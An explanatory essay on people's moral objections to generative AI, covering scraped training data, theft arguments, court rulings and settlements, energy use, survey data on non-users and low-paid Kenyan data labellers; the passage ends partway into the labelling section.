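# Moral objections to generative AI: labour, creative dignity, environmental cost and the case for refusing it

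## What it means to refuse generative AI on moral grounds

Generative AI models are trained on large collections of human work to produce new text, images, sound, video or code on request. The best-known example is the chatbot ChatGPT, and another is Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into pictures. Most people who worry about these systems want companies to make them safer or fairer. A smaller group holds that people should not use generative AI, or that it should not exist, however useful it becomes. Some of them object that companies took the work of writers, artists and programmers without asking. Others point to the low-paid workers who prepare the training data, or to illustrators and musicians who lose commissions to AI. Many think that machine imitation demeans the effort people put into making things, and many cite the electricity and water that data centres consume.

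Refusing generative AI on moral grounds means giving up a benefit for a moral reason, which distinguishes it from ordinary non-use. An illustrator refuses in this sense if she could save an hour a day with an image generator but leaves it alone because she thinks its makers robbed her colleagues. A retired man who has never opened a chatbot because he has no need of one is only a non-user.

### How developers make and run a model

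Developers begin by collecting human work. In the essay *Generative AI vegetarianism* (2026), the Canadian technologist Sean Boots lists the usual sources as the publicly available text of the internet, millions of scanned books and transcripts of online videos. Programs called scrapers copy web pages, mostly without anyone's permission, which gives rise to the objections about consent and payment. Balaam (2025), a programmer, adds another objection in *Why I Don't Use AI*. Websites let search engines index their pages in return for visitors, and programmers publish free code on condition that anyone who reuses it credits them. Balaam argues that AI companies take the material without sending visitors back or giving credit.

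In the next stage, training, a language model starts as an enormous set of random numbers. The training program gives it a stretch of text, has it predict what follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the numbers encode a great deal about how people write. Many image models instead learn to remove noise that the program has added to pictures. The finished model can sometimes reproduce passages from the original collection, although it does not look them up there, which is why people disagree sharply over whether it has copied or learned. Training a large model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so part of the environmental objection concerns this stage.

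After that process, a model will continue any text you give it, including vile text. Companies therefore hire people to classify images, write sample answers and rate the model's attempts, then train it further towards the answers people rated highly. Balaam's second reason for abstaining is that millions of people do this work, most for very little money, and some are traumatised by what they have to look at. Objections about exploitation mainly concern this work.

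Inference, the running of the finished model, happens every time somebody makes a request. Chips in a data centre run the whole model again for each fragment of a word in the reply. Inference is the only stage that an extra request directly adds to. The company has already collected the books, paid the raters and used the electricity for training, and a new request adds to those only in so far as demand funds the next model. Some models are small enough to run on a laptop, which takes inference out of the data centre but doesn't change where the training data came from.

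The remaining objections are about what people do with the output. Employers displace workers when they use it in place of a person, and the charge that generative AI demeans creative work is about what people accept as art.

### Reasons, rules and degrees of refusal

A pro tanto reason is a moral reason for or against an act, but one that other reasons can outweigh. If you promise to help a friend move house and your child falls ill that morning, you may stay at home, but you owe your friend an apology because the promise counts even when it is outweighed. A constraint is a moral rule that forbids an act even when breaking the rule would do more good. For example, a teacher must not punish an innocent pupil, even if doing so would frighten a rowdy class into a month of good behaviour.

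Environmental objections normally supply pro tanto reasons, meaning reasons that can be outweighed, since a model that saved more energy than it used would largely escape them. People who speak of theft usually mean that taking the work violated a moral constraint. Evidence of great benefits is therefore a good reply to the environmental objection, but not, on its own, to the charge of theft.

An objection can also be contingent, meaning it would lapse if a particular fault were corrected, or in principle, meaning it would remain after every correctable fault was gone. The software developer Jacob Kaplan-Moss agrees with most vegetarian arguments but eats meat anyway. One reason given in Kaplan-Moss's *This isn't a post about eating meat* is that most of the environmental and social damage comes from industrial farming and could be avoided by producing meat differently. Objections to that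 damage are contingent. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill an animal for food, however kindly the farmer raised it, objects in principle.

Objections to generative AI divide in the same way. Willison (2022), a programmer writing when image generators were new, said he would gladly promote a "vegan model" trained only on out-of-copyright pictures. Such a model would satisfy someone who objects only on copyright grounds, but not someone who believes that art must be made by a person. An objection can also be both a constraint and contingent. The charge of theft typically is both, because no amount of benefit excuses the taking, yet the charge would not apply to a model whose makers took nothing.

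Refusal also comes in degrees, as it does with alcohol. Someone who will not drink at lunch on working days refuses one use, while a teetotaller abstains. Regulars who stay away from a pub until the landlord rehires a barmaid he sacked unfairly are boycotting it, and they mean to come back. Campaigners for prohibition want abolition.

In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, some participants treated non-use as a spectrum. One who opposed a good deal of generative AI still thought it acceptable for animators if it made the job a bit easier. Others abstained in solidarity with artists whose work companies had scraped. A French call of June 2026 proposed a boycott, which needs many participants and usually a demand. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, accepts that AI risks terrible harm but denies that anyone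 can uninvent it or boycott it out of existence. A person can therefore accept nearly every objection to AI and still reject abolition as a goal.

The refuser's aim also matters. The design studio Big Medium reprints an exchange from a *New York Times* advice column in which a reader who found the whole enterprise immoral asked what to do. The columnist answered that one person's abstention would make little difference to the companies, and advised using AI sparingly and putting the outrage into organised labour or climate groups. This is sensible advice for somebody who wants to change the industry, but it doesn't answer a reader who thinks using the product is itself wrong and never expected his refusal to slow the companies down.

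### Eugen Rochko's list

Eugen Rochko created Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independent servers, and led it for a decade before stepping down in 2025. He has a degree in computer science with a minor in philosophy and has built simple text generators for fun, so his dislike of the technology does not come from ignorance. His web page *Objections to "AI"* exists, he says, to save him time arguing. It groups his objections as ethical, individual and societal. The table below lists most of them, with the stage or activity where each arises and a change that might address it.

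| Rochko's objection | Where it arises | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies train on stolen work | Collecting | Licensed or out-of-copyright data |
| It wastes energy while the climate warms | Training and inference | Clean power; uses worth the energy |
| Economic and political power passes to a few billionaires | Ownership of models | Public or widely shared ownership |
| Generated material buries genuine information | Publishing output | Reliable labelling, in part |
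| Users lose skills, and the young never gain them | Habits of use | Using models to practise and learn |
| People lose jobs or income | Employers' use of output | Job protection; sharing the gains |
| Creative work loses its point without other people | Making things alone with a model | Probably nothing |
| Culture becomes an average of itself | Output in bulk | More varied models, in part |

The right-hand column suggests that the list combines different positions. Most of the objections depend on circumstances that could change. The one about creative work is close to an objection in principle, and so is part of the entry on polluted information, where Rochko also complains that generated work lacks intent, which a label would not supply.

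Some entries are not moral objections in the ordinary sense. Rochko ends his point about jobs by telling readers that it is not in their interest to contribute to a future in which they become replaceable. His remarks on skill, which he compares to his own fading French, also concern the user's own good. These may be excellent reasons not to use generative AI, but they do not show that a person who uses it wrongs anybody, at least until the harm falls on someone else, as it would with children who never learn to think for themselves.

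Rochko says that he objects to large language models, which produce text, but his examples include misleading pictures of baby peacocks, fake cat videos, album covers and synthetic instruments, much of which comes from other kinds of model. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that "AI" does not refer to any single thing, so criticism can shift from one target to another without anyone noticing. They describe protest posters that mix killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. The campaign page *Why No AI?* likewise lists wrongful police stops caused by licence-plate cameras beside complaints about scraped novels, although a fault in a camera system is not evidence against a text generator.

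The grounds for refusal are also sometimes in tension. Rochko calls the output unreliable and possibly meaningless, yet expects it to take people's jobs. Both can be true, because an employer may replace good work with worse, but the poorer the models are, the harder the job losses are to explain. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. If companies had to license every book, the richest could best afford it, and power would become more concentrated. A more efficient model uses less electricity per answer but also makes it cheaper to replace a human employee.

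The computer scientist William Bowman sympathises with the thought that something is ethically wrong with generative AI. But in *Against Vibes Part 2*, Bowman (2026) finds that he cannot take the usual arguments seriously as people state them, partly because each turns out to be more complicated once one looks into it. That is a fair criticism of lists of objections, but a list can still be useful. Several pro tanto reasons can together make a decisive case even if none is decisive alone, much as a long commute, a dull boss and poor pay may together justify leaving a job when any one of them would be bearable. Any reason that fails has to be removed from the list. Boots, by contrast, tells readers that one or two items that resonate are enough to justify giving up the tools, which is true only if those one or two are sufficient reasons on their own.

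### "AI vegans"

The comparison with diet has given people who refuse AI a name, "AI vegans". Willison drew the comparison in 2022. He ate meat himself, respected vegans' informed choice to abstain, and expected some people to decide that models trained on copyrighted images went against their values. David Joyner, an associate dean of computing at Georgia Tech, developed the comparison in *'AI Veganism'*, published in The Conversation in July 2025. He defines an AI vegan as someone who abstains from AI as a vegan abstains from animal products, and he finds three parallels. Vegans worry about the treatment of animals, and AI vegans worry about creators who never agreed to supply training data. Both worry about the environment. Vegans may also worry about their own health, and AI vegans about losing the habit of critical thought.

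Joyner's more interesting claim is that the standard account of how technologies spread may fail for AI. In that account, enthusiasts adopt a technology first and sceptics, the "laggards", follow years later once it has become familiar. Vegans do not return to meat simply by getting used to it, because their objection was never that it was unfamiliar, and the same may hold for people who object to how companies build models. Joyner adds that many refusers look like typical early adopters, citing research on hesitancy among college students. His argument from the refusers' reasons is good. The evidence about students is weaker, since belonging to a group that usually adopts early does not make a particular student an early adopter, and a study of present reluctance cannot show that the reluctance will last.

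Boots prefers the milder term "vegetarian". He switches off the assistants on his phone and laptop, avoids AI-generated books and music, and picks software without AI features. He keeps his spam filter and spellchecker, and in his day job he is keen to help people use AI tools to make government data more accessible. He calls this a lifestyle choice and says he is not judging anyone. That description suits a personal preference better than an objection to theft or exploitation.

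### How many people avoid AI, and why

Estimates of non-use vary a good deal. In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that 51% never use chatbots. In May, Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% had used a language model in the past week. Weekly users can hardly outnumber people who ever use chatbots, so the gap must come largely from differences in wording, sampling and date. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, as of August, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year.

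Few of these surveys reveal much about morality. Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users which of five possible reasons were major ones. Lack of interest was the most common, at 60%, followed by worry about personal information (54%), distrust of the answers (45%) and not knowing how to use a chatbot (29%). Only 3% chose fear of what others would think. The list did not include stolen work, exploited labour or the climate.

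Andy Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports on a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees in February 2026. Among those whose employers provide AI tools and who never use them, 43% said they were ethically opposed to using AI. The same share cited privacy and security, and 46% preferred to keep working as they do now. The 43% figure covers only workplaces that supply the tools, and respondents who chose "ethically opposed" may have been thinking of artists, carbon emissions or cheating.

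The best evidence on the content of the objection comes from scientists who write their own code. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 868 of them in July and August 2025 for *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*. Those who had never tried generative AI for programming, or had tried it and given up, could explain why in their own words, and 210 did. Two of the researchers sorted the answers into themes. Ethics appeared in 45 answers (21%), the same number as the wish to stay self-reliant. Slightly fewer answers mentioned having no need for the tools (42), finding them inefficient (41) or finding them inaccurate (40).

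O'Brien and colleagues then sorted the ethical answers by concern, counting an answer under every heading that fitted. The environment came up 25 times and the conduct of AI companies, including their use of training data, 24 times. General mistrust came up 13 times, degraded code and professional standards five times each, and a wider loss of skill twice. Some of the mistrust looks more technical than moral, since the sample answer under that heading mentions only the "serious limitations" of machine learning.

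These scientists raised ethics unprompted, which makes their 21% more informative in one way than Gallup's 43%. But there were only 45 of them, about 5% of everyone O'Brien and colleagues surveyed, and the survey used a convenience sample made up almost entirely of American academics, many of them graduate students.

The evidence for Joyner's prediction is mixed. Non-use is falling. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never use AI professionally fell from 58% in April 2025 to 45% that November, and Rainie and Anderson's figure for weekly use rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65%. Age still predicts who stays out, as one would expect if non-users were simply late adopters: 77% of people over 65 never use chatbots, against 34% of those under 30. But *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults are the most likely to expect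 AI to be bad for society and for themselves, despite using chatbots more. None of these surveys follows the same refusers from year to year, and the shrinking group of non-users could well contain a growing proportion of convinced refusers. Some people who oppose AI also use it. In Kemp's survey, a quarter of employees who used AI infrequently at work said they were ethically opposed to it.

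## Whether training on work without permission steals it

People who refuse generative AI often say that companies stole the training data, but they seldom explain what "stole" means when authors still have their books. In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze (2024) tried to work this out from the slogans of artists who began protesting in 2022, after a picture made largely by the image generator Midjourney won a fine arts prize at the Colorado State Fair. Goetze leaves aside whether such pictures are art, since critics once raised much the same objection to photography, and asks what the developers did to the artists whose work they used.

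### From heist to stolen labour

A 2023 open letter asking publishers not to use AI illustration called image generators "effectively the greatest art heist in history". Goetze says this is obviously false if taken literally, because scrapers copy digital files and the artists keep the originals. Goetze takes "heist" as emphasis and thinks anyone who rebuts the literal claim is arguing in bad faith. That seems too quick, because the word "theft" gets its force from cases like burglary, which are dreadful largely because the victim's things are gone. If nothing is gone, accusers need to explain what the wrong is.

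Plagiarism is a better candidate, since a plagiarist takes credit for a work without taking the work itself. Nicholas Carlini and other computer scientists showed in 2023 that certain prompts make an image generator produce a low-resolution near-duplicate of a picture in its training set. But such copying is uncommon, so it can't make AI images in general stolen. Students also plagiarise by handing in work that someone else did for them, and a generator makes that easy. This is wrong because it deceives the teacher, so it isn't wrong if the assignment was to write a good prompt.

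Imitation of style comes closer to what artists complain about. Soon after the release of Stable Diffusion, users found that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist, to a prompt produced better fantasy scenes. Stability AI, the company behind the model, disabled this only after he objected in public. Trolls had already doctored the cartoonist Sarah Andersen's comics to carry racist messages when she learned that generators could mimic her drawing too. But novices have always copied their heroes, and nobody can say exactly when inspiration becomes theft. Goetze concedes that even if style theft is common, it doesn't show that every use of an image generator is theft.

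The remaining possibility is that training steals labour. Marxists have long said that employers steal labour by paying workers less than their work is worth, but artists do not work for AI developers and usually own their tools. Goetze finds a different idea in a digital artist's tweet, since deleted. In the example, bakers buy wheat from farmers, and someone builds robots that fly to a farmer's field, harvest the wheat without asking and deliver it to bakers. Enthusiasts say that bread is bread, and the farmer answers that they have taken part of her income.

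Goetze turns the parable into an argument by borrowing from John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that people acquire property through their work. Goetze does not number the steps, but they are roughly as follows.

1. Each person owns herself, and therefore owns her labour.
2. When she works on materials that she is free to use, she mixes her labour with them and comes to own the product.
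3. Making art is labour of this kind. Its materials are language, ideas, stories, techniques and works in the public domain, which nobody owns.
4. So artists own the works they make.
5. To use what someone owns, without her permission or any accepted practice that allows it, is to steal it.
6. AI developers used billions of works in this way.
7. So AI developers stole those works, and had no right to build models from them.

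Goetze says that a thief who bakes a cake from stolen grain has no claim to the cake, even though he put in some work of his own.

### Whether work makes a picture yours

Locke's theory has well-known problems even when applied to physical things. Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or merely wastes the juice. Goetze sets that dispute aside and defends extending the theory from fields to pictures. The French philosopher Denis Diderot thought that an author's claim was stronger than a farmer's, because nothing belongs to a person more fully than her thoughts. Some philosophers reply that Locke's theory rewards the pains of labour, and that making art is a pleasure. Goetze answers that anyone who knows an artist knows it is not always a pleasure, and that a farmer who loves farming still owns his crop.

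Goetze counts mathematics, stories and artistic methods among the things nobody can own, but people laboured to produce those too. A theorem may take ten years to discover. So labour is not enough to create ownership, and some further principle must explain why a painter owns her painting but not the method she invented. This matters because much of what training extracts from a picture looks more like the method. Goetze can reply that a developer has to copy the picture to extract anything from it. That is true, but the complaint is then about a copy that perhaps nobody will ever look at, rather than what the model retains.

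Drawings also differ from Locke's crops in that copying one leaves its owner with the original, which the slogans about heists overlooked. If a woman gathers acorns, nobody else can eat them without depriving her, so her right to them has to exclude other people. Goetze answers that theft doesn't require a loss. A neighbour who borrows your car while you sleep, drives it carefully and returns it with a full tank has wronged you, though you are no worse off. In Goetze's view, every kind of theft is wrong because using what belongs to someone without her consent disrespects her.

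The car example is convincing because nobody doubts whose car it is. People need permission only for things over which somebody else has a claim. No one needs a shopkeeper's consent to read his sign, for example. The lack of consent can therefore explain why taking someone's property is wrong, but it can't establish that the property is theirs. An artist who objects only that developers didn't get consent still needs a separate reason for thinking that training required it.

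### Learning from other people's work

Developers usually reply that models learn as people do. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft over the use of their articles. TechSpot's *Microsoft exec says AI training might be the "largest labor theft in human history"* (2026) reports that the two companies compare training on the articles to a student reading books and defend it as fair use, a doctrine of American law that allows some copying without permission. Early in the case, the *Columbia Journalism Review* reported OpenAI's related argument that nobody should be able to monopolise facts and that the Times itself re-reports stories other papers uncovered.

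Goetze treats the comparison with human learning as the main objection, and it is awkward for the Lockean argument. Artists constantly study and imitate one another without asking permission. Unless most art is theft too, it is hard to see why the same thing becomes theft when a company does it.

Goetze's best answer is that people share their work for particular purposes. An artist who posts drawings knows that other artists will study them, and is generally glad. Until recently, hardly any artists knew that companies were collecting those drawings to build image generators. Goetze follows the philosopher Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, who hold that taking information from others is normally impermissible. Secretly copying someone's notes, for example, is wrong even if good comes of it. Artists accept the practice of studying each other's work, which lifts the prohibition, but no accepted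 practice covered mass scraping, so developers had to ask. Goetze compares the artists to people who gave Facebook their personal details to keep up with friends, then found the company using those details to target advertisements.

This explains why a student may do what a company may not. Its weakness is that the notes in its example are private. With published work, the default seems to be that no permission is needed. A scholar can count how often Dickens used the word "fog" without asking anyone, and could have done so while Dickens was alive. Search engines have copied most of the web since the 1990s, and few site owners considered it theft. But site owners tolerated the copying in return for readers, and Balaam accuses AI companies of breaking that exchange. The exchange may support Goetze's conclusion better than Locke does, because people actually relied on it.

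Posting work online does not necessarily mean agreeing to its use in training. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, said in 2024 that everyone had understood since the 1990s that others could freely copy what was on the open web. The blogger Tsai, in *Microsoft's Suleyman on AI Scraping*, repeats the observation that many people "compromised their rights" by posting on social media, but does not accept that training a model until it can reproduce an article is fair use. Accepting a platform's terms may well give the platform a legal licence, but moral consent requires some idea of what one is agreeing to, and a photographer who joined Instagram in 2012 could not have foreseen this use of her pictures. That argument gets weaker every year, because someone who posts a picture today knows what may happen to it. She may still object, just as people who know that pickpockets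 work a certain station do not consent to losing their wallets. A developer would say that this comparison assumes training is theft, which is what the artist has to prove.

Some evidence on whether people had accepted the use of their work for training comes from inside Microsoft. In September 2026 the court hearing the publishers' case unsealed a 92-page brief that quotes Brent Hecht, the company's director of applied science. Constantin (2026), in *The largest theft of labor in human history*, reports that Hecht expected the public to end up regarding this use of its work as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". In another document he called it perhaps the largest theft of labour in history. Several headlines presented him as a Microsoft executive judging his employer. Constantin points out that he is a research scientist, not a board member or the chief executive, and the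 first remark is a prediction of public opinion. The publishers' lawyers also chose the quotations. Even so, a company scientist who expected the public to regard the practice as theft can hardly have believed that everyone had already agreed to it.

### Fair shares and conquest

Goetze has two further replies to the comparison with human learning. The first draws on Locke, who allowed people to take from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Copying uses nothing up, so the rule does not apply directly, but Goetze thinks the idea behind it does. A generator draws on billions of pictures at once and works much faster than a human artist, who uses a limited number of references, so it leaves too few chances for others by "suffocating the competition". The second reply uses John Rawls's principle that inequalities in goods such as income, opportunity and the bases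 of self-respect must benefit the worst off. Goetze argues that image generators instead enrich large companies at the expense of artists, and damage self-respect by overriding artists' wishes on a huge scale. The illustrator Karla Ortiz said of her scraped pictures, "It feels like my identity."

Much of this would be true even if the developers had stolen nothing. If a company bought a licence for every picture and then drove the same illustrators out of work, the result would be just as unequal, as Goetze admits in saying that royalties would not remove the injustice. A very productive human painter might also ruin her rivals, and nobody would call her a thief. The appeal to Rawls is also weak, because his principle governs a society's basic institutions and concerns its worst-off members, who may not be illustrators. The point about self-respect is stronger, but it depends on the earlier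 claim that developers had a duty to ask permission.

Goetze's other reply is a historical comparison. The writer Shoshana Zuboff describes a "conquest pattern" in which a powerful party seizes a resource, declares a right to it and profits, while the people who had it before lose their way of life. Goetze sees this pattern in colonial land seizures and again in the scraping of art. The comparison conveys why scraping feels worse to artists than an ordinary breach of etiquette. But it doesn't prove theft, because it assumes what it would need to show. We call the seizure of land robbery because we already know that the land belonged to other people and that they no longer had it afterwards.

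### Critics of the industry who reject the property claim

Some of the sharpest opponents of AI companies reject the argument that training is theft. Bowman finds it odd to hear complaints about stolen work from people who get their films from pirate sites. He asks who would be harmed if he pirated all the *Fast and Furious* films, or trained a model that reproduces free software. He thinks copyright itself is bad, a monopoly that lasts seventy years after the author's death. He objects instead to the AI industry's power. He argues that the industry is replacing skilled workers with capital that it owns and forcing its products into search, customer service and policing, and that people ought to deny it that power.

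Bowman counts an act as wrong only if it causes harm, so he sees nothing wrong with a harmless trespass. Anyone who thinks the neighbour should have left the car alone will disagree with him, whatever they think of AI. His claim that downloading copyrighted material is not a violation is weak, since a download makes a copy, and one company has now paid a large sum over its downloads. He also doubts that training has hurt book publishers. There is some evidence of harm to news publishers. The unsealed brief cites Microsoft's own figures, according to which its Copilot assistant cut click-throughs to news sites by up to 94%.

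Clarissou (2023), in *Artisanal Intelligence*, argues from a Marxist position that scraping pictures online is neither theft nor the enclosure of a commons, because the pictures can be reproduced without limit. Clarissou says artists who demand ownership of their output are thinking like small business owners, though most people in film, animation and games are wage workers. The artists' campaign for stronger copyright allied itself with a lobby group whose members include Disney, Netflix and Getty, which have long used copyright against small artists. Clarissou would rather see unions bargain over who keeps the rights to a work and when employers may use AI.

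Clarissou also quotes Alin Rautoiu on a practical difficulty with royalties. A generator that can passably imitate a star illustrator such as Kim Jung Gi has also learned from many other people, including whoever typed the captions, often anonymous data-entry staff. If companies paid royalties whenever a user typed a famous name, the famous would collect the value that all the others had added. This is a strong objection to that remedy. But neither it nor Disney's bad character shows that the others had no claim, because a person can be wronged even if the law that would protect her does more harm than good.

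### A right against training

In a 2026 article, James McIntyre asks whether any right would stop companies from training on a novel while still letting novelists read it. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) summarises and criticises his argument. McIntyre first considers giving creators a right as strong as a patent, which would cover uses that copyright allows. Human readers' right to freedom of thought would usually outweigh the creator's right. A model has no freedom of thought to protect, so the creator's right would still apply to AI training. But McIntyre ultimately doubts that creators have such extensive rights.

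McIntyre's preferred argument is that the owner of a website may admit readers but exclude the crawlers that collect training data, just as an art gallery may admit visitors but forbid photography. This fits cases in which a company has ignored a site's posted instructions to crawlers. Bozenhard objects that the argument gives the right to the wrong person, since most artists do not own the sites where people see their work. McIntyre expects artists to negotiate with the owners, but few can do so with a powerful gallery, let alone with Meta. Meta trains its own models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and users in many countries have no practical way to opt out.

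Bozenhard proposes a different basis, which he calls inspirational responsibility. People who draw on others' work can be praised or blamed for it, or asked for their reasons. James Joyce deserves praise for what he did with Homer and a plagiarist deserves blame, but a model deserves neither because it is not a person. Bozenhard thinks creative life depends on this responsibility, which sustains things like attribution, originality and trust between colleagues. He thinks this difference between people and models justifies restricting machine learning without restricting human learning.

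The difference is real, but it does not obviously give anyone a right to forbid training. A search index cannot be held responsible for what it absorbs either, and authors do not usually feel wronged by one. Besides, engineers and managers chose the training data, and anyone may ask them for their reasons. Bozenhard anticipates this objection and replies that there may then be too much responsibility, spread among many people. That is a problem for a court assigning blame, but it is an odd reason to treat the learning as nobody's act. He leaves open what property right could follow from his idea.

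### Credit that nobody took

Credit is separate from property, and a writer may care about it more. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a scholar who asks a chatbot to help with a paragraph, and the result closely follows the ideas in an obscure 1975 paper by Smith. The scholar has never heard of Smith and the chatbot does not mention her, so she goes uncited. The scholar hasn't plagiarised in the usual sense, because nobody can cite a source they don't know exists. Earp and colleagues call this something like a "perpetratorless crime".

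Ordinary plagiarism wrongly gives one person credit she has not earned and denies another credit she is owed. If the scholar discloses that she used a chatbot, she no longer takes unearned credit, but Smith still goes uncredited. Smith's critics are left out too, so later scholars may repeat a mistake that someone corrected in 1978. Earp and colleagues grant that something similar happens when a senior colleague passes on an idea whose source he has forgotten. With chatbots it could happen far more often, and there is no colleague to share the blame.

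How much Smith loses depends on whether her paper influenced the paragraph. The Bible appears so often in training data that its influence on a model is certain. One obscure article among millions may have made no difference, and the model might have produced the same idea without it. The loss of credit is therefore hard to prove in any single case, even where it is likely across thousands. Objecting to that loss doesn't require a theory of property, since a scholar who gives her papers away and wants everybody to copy them can still want her name attached.

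### What the courts have decided

Whether training is legal does not settle whether it is wrong. American courts judge fair use largely by what the copier does with the work and how this affects the market for it, so they can find training lawful without deciding whether the author deserved to be asked. An infringement might also harm nobody. The main rulings so far concern different acts by different companies.

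| Case | Court and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Federal court, Delaware, February 2025 | The judge rejected fair use where Ross had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing search tool, which was not generative |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Federal court, San Francisco, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but building a library of pirated copies was not |
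| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Federal court, San Francisco, June 2025 | Meta won because the authors had not proved harm to their market; the judge thought such training would often be unlawful |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | High Court, London, November 2025 | Getty dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain; the judge held that the model is not an infringing copy, since it stores no pictures |
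| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Regional Court, Munich, November 2025 | OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics, which the court treated as copying |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft* | Federal court, New York | Undecided when the court unsealed the publishers' brief in September 2026 |

The London and Munich courts seem to contradict each other on whether a model contains the works it learned from, but they applied different laws to different facts. The chatbot in the German case could recite the lyrics at issue on request. The factual findings are more useful to a moral argument than the verdicts. Models memorise some works, and at least one leading company stocked its library from pirate sites.

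The allegations go further in the New York case, where the New York Times' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) says that Microsoft and OpenAI gave its articles particular emphasis in training and now "free-ride" on its investment in journalism. *New York Times alleges deeper Microsoft involvement in OpenAI model training* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the newspaper also accuses Microsoft of supplying OpenAI with scraping software and unauthorised copyrighted works. Free-riding is probably what many people mean by theft. It means enjoying something that others paid to produce without sharing the cost, and it can be unfair even when the free-rider takes no one's property. Hecht wrote that winning the case might require Microsoft and OpenAI to "make a complete mockery of the idea of fair use".

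### Three thousand dollars a book

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, settled the Bartz case for $1.5 billion, and a federal judge gave final approval in July 2026. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the agreement covers more than 482,000 books. That is about $3,100 per book before legal fees, or $1,550 for an author who splits the money equally with her publisher. American law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so the payment is about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the payment was too small.

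Anthropic's settlement compensates authors for pirated copies of their books, not for training, which the first judge in the case, William Alsup, had already found lawful. Alsup had also found that Anthropic took millions of books from pirate websites. No one was paid for most of those files, because many were duplicates and others lacked the US Copyright Office registration that the settlement required.

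Whether payment makes up for not having asked depends on what kind of right the author had. Some rights let others act first and pay later. A driver who dents your car, for example, usually owes you only the repair. Other rights give the holder a decision, so a surgeon who takes a kidney without asking can't make up for it by paying generously. The law on creative work already includes some rights of the first kind, though authors like to think of their books in the second way. In the United States, a band may release its own version of a published song for a fixed fee, even if the songwriter objects. But a legislature made that rule, and songwriters know it when they publish, whereas Anthropic decided the terms of its use alone and paid after three authors had sued.

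Authors or publishers have claimed compensation for about 91% of the books. Claiming it is not consent after the fact, just as a burglary victim who accepts compensation has agreed only to stop pursuing the burglar. An author can forgive, and some claimants may have no further complaint, but that is for each of them to say, regardless of the size of the fund.

Consent is easier to judge on its own when companies have paid for the books. According to TechSpot, AI developers are quietly buying, scanning and destroying millions of books for training material. They pay what any reader would, but they don't ask permission. The comparison with a student is strongest here, since a student may buy a second-hand novel, learn everything she can from it and throw it away. The remaining complaint is Goetze's, that people sell books to readers and never agreed to this use. That is reasonable, but "theft"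 seems the wrong word for it. The word fits much better when a company takes a book from a pirate site instead of buying it.

### Models trained with permission

Goetze says in a footnote that a model trained on public-domain material, or with the original creators' permission, would avoid the ethical faults of the popular image generators. Willison's "vegan model" would therefore not be open to the charge of theft. Goetze's worry about unequal shares would still apply, as the remark about royalties shows, though artists who could refuse would be better able to bargain.

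A work can be licensed for AI training without its creator's meaningful consent. A publisher may be entitled to license a novel even if the novelist objects, and a platform may rely on terms that its users accepted years ago for another purpose. Adobe advertised its image generator Firefly as trained on licensed and out-of-copyright pictures, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of them came from other AI generators, including Midjourney. Open licences also have conditions, such as crediting programmers, which Balaam says AI companies fail to do. Licensing all the training data would not solve the problem of credit either, because the model would still not cite Smith.

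Developers reply that the objection is moot because nobody can build a useful model on such terms. TechSpot reports that OpenAI has called it impossible to train AI without copyrighted material, and that Nick Clegg, formerly of Meta, said that enforcing copyright would kill the industry almost at once. This reply won't persuade someone who thinks the taking is wrong whatever its benefits, since a builder who cannot afford bricks has no right to take his neighbour's. It also overstates the difficulty. In June 2025, researchers working with the non-profit group EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, along with two small models trained on it. These did about as well as models of the same size that Meta had released in 2023. Someone who refuses AI only because of the taking could run one of them on a laptop today, but it would be a much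 worse assistant than the ones her colleagues use.

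## Underpaid workers who label and moderate training data

The people who label training data agreed to the work and were paid for it, unlike the writers whose books were included without their consent. An objection on the labellers' behalf therefore has to concern the terms of the work or its effects on them.

### The work and the pay

Most of the work is tedious rather than shocking. Labellers mark pedestrians in street photographs so that driverless cars can recognise them, and raters pick the better of two chatbot answers. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that workers have to sort and annotate thousands of examples before a model can write an autopsy report. Some jobs are much worse. A company that wants its chatbot to avoid describing child abuse needs software that recognises such descriptions, and people have to read and label the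 passages used to train it.

In the best-documented case, Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME, in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, that OpenAI began sending such passages in November 2021 to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with labellers in Kenya, Uganda and India. About three dozen of Sama's Kenyan staff did the work and took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Three of them said Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the number at 70 and the pay at $1.46 to $3.74. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful.

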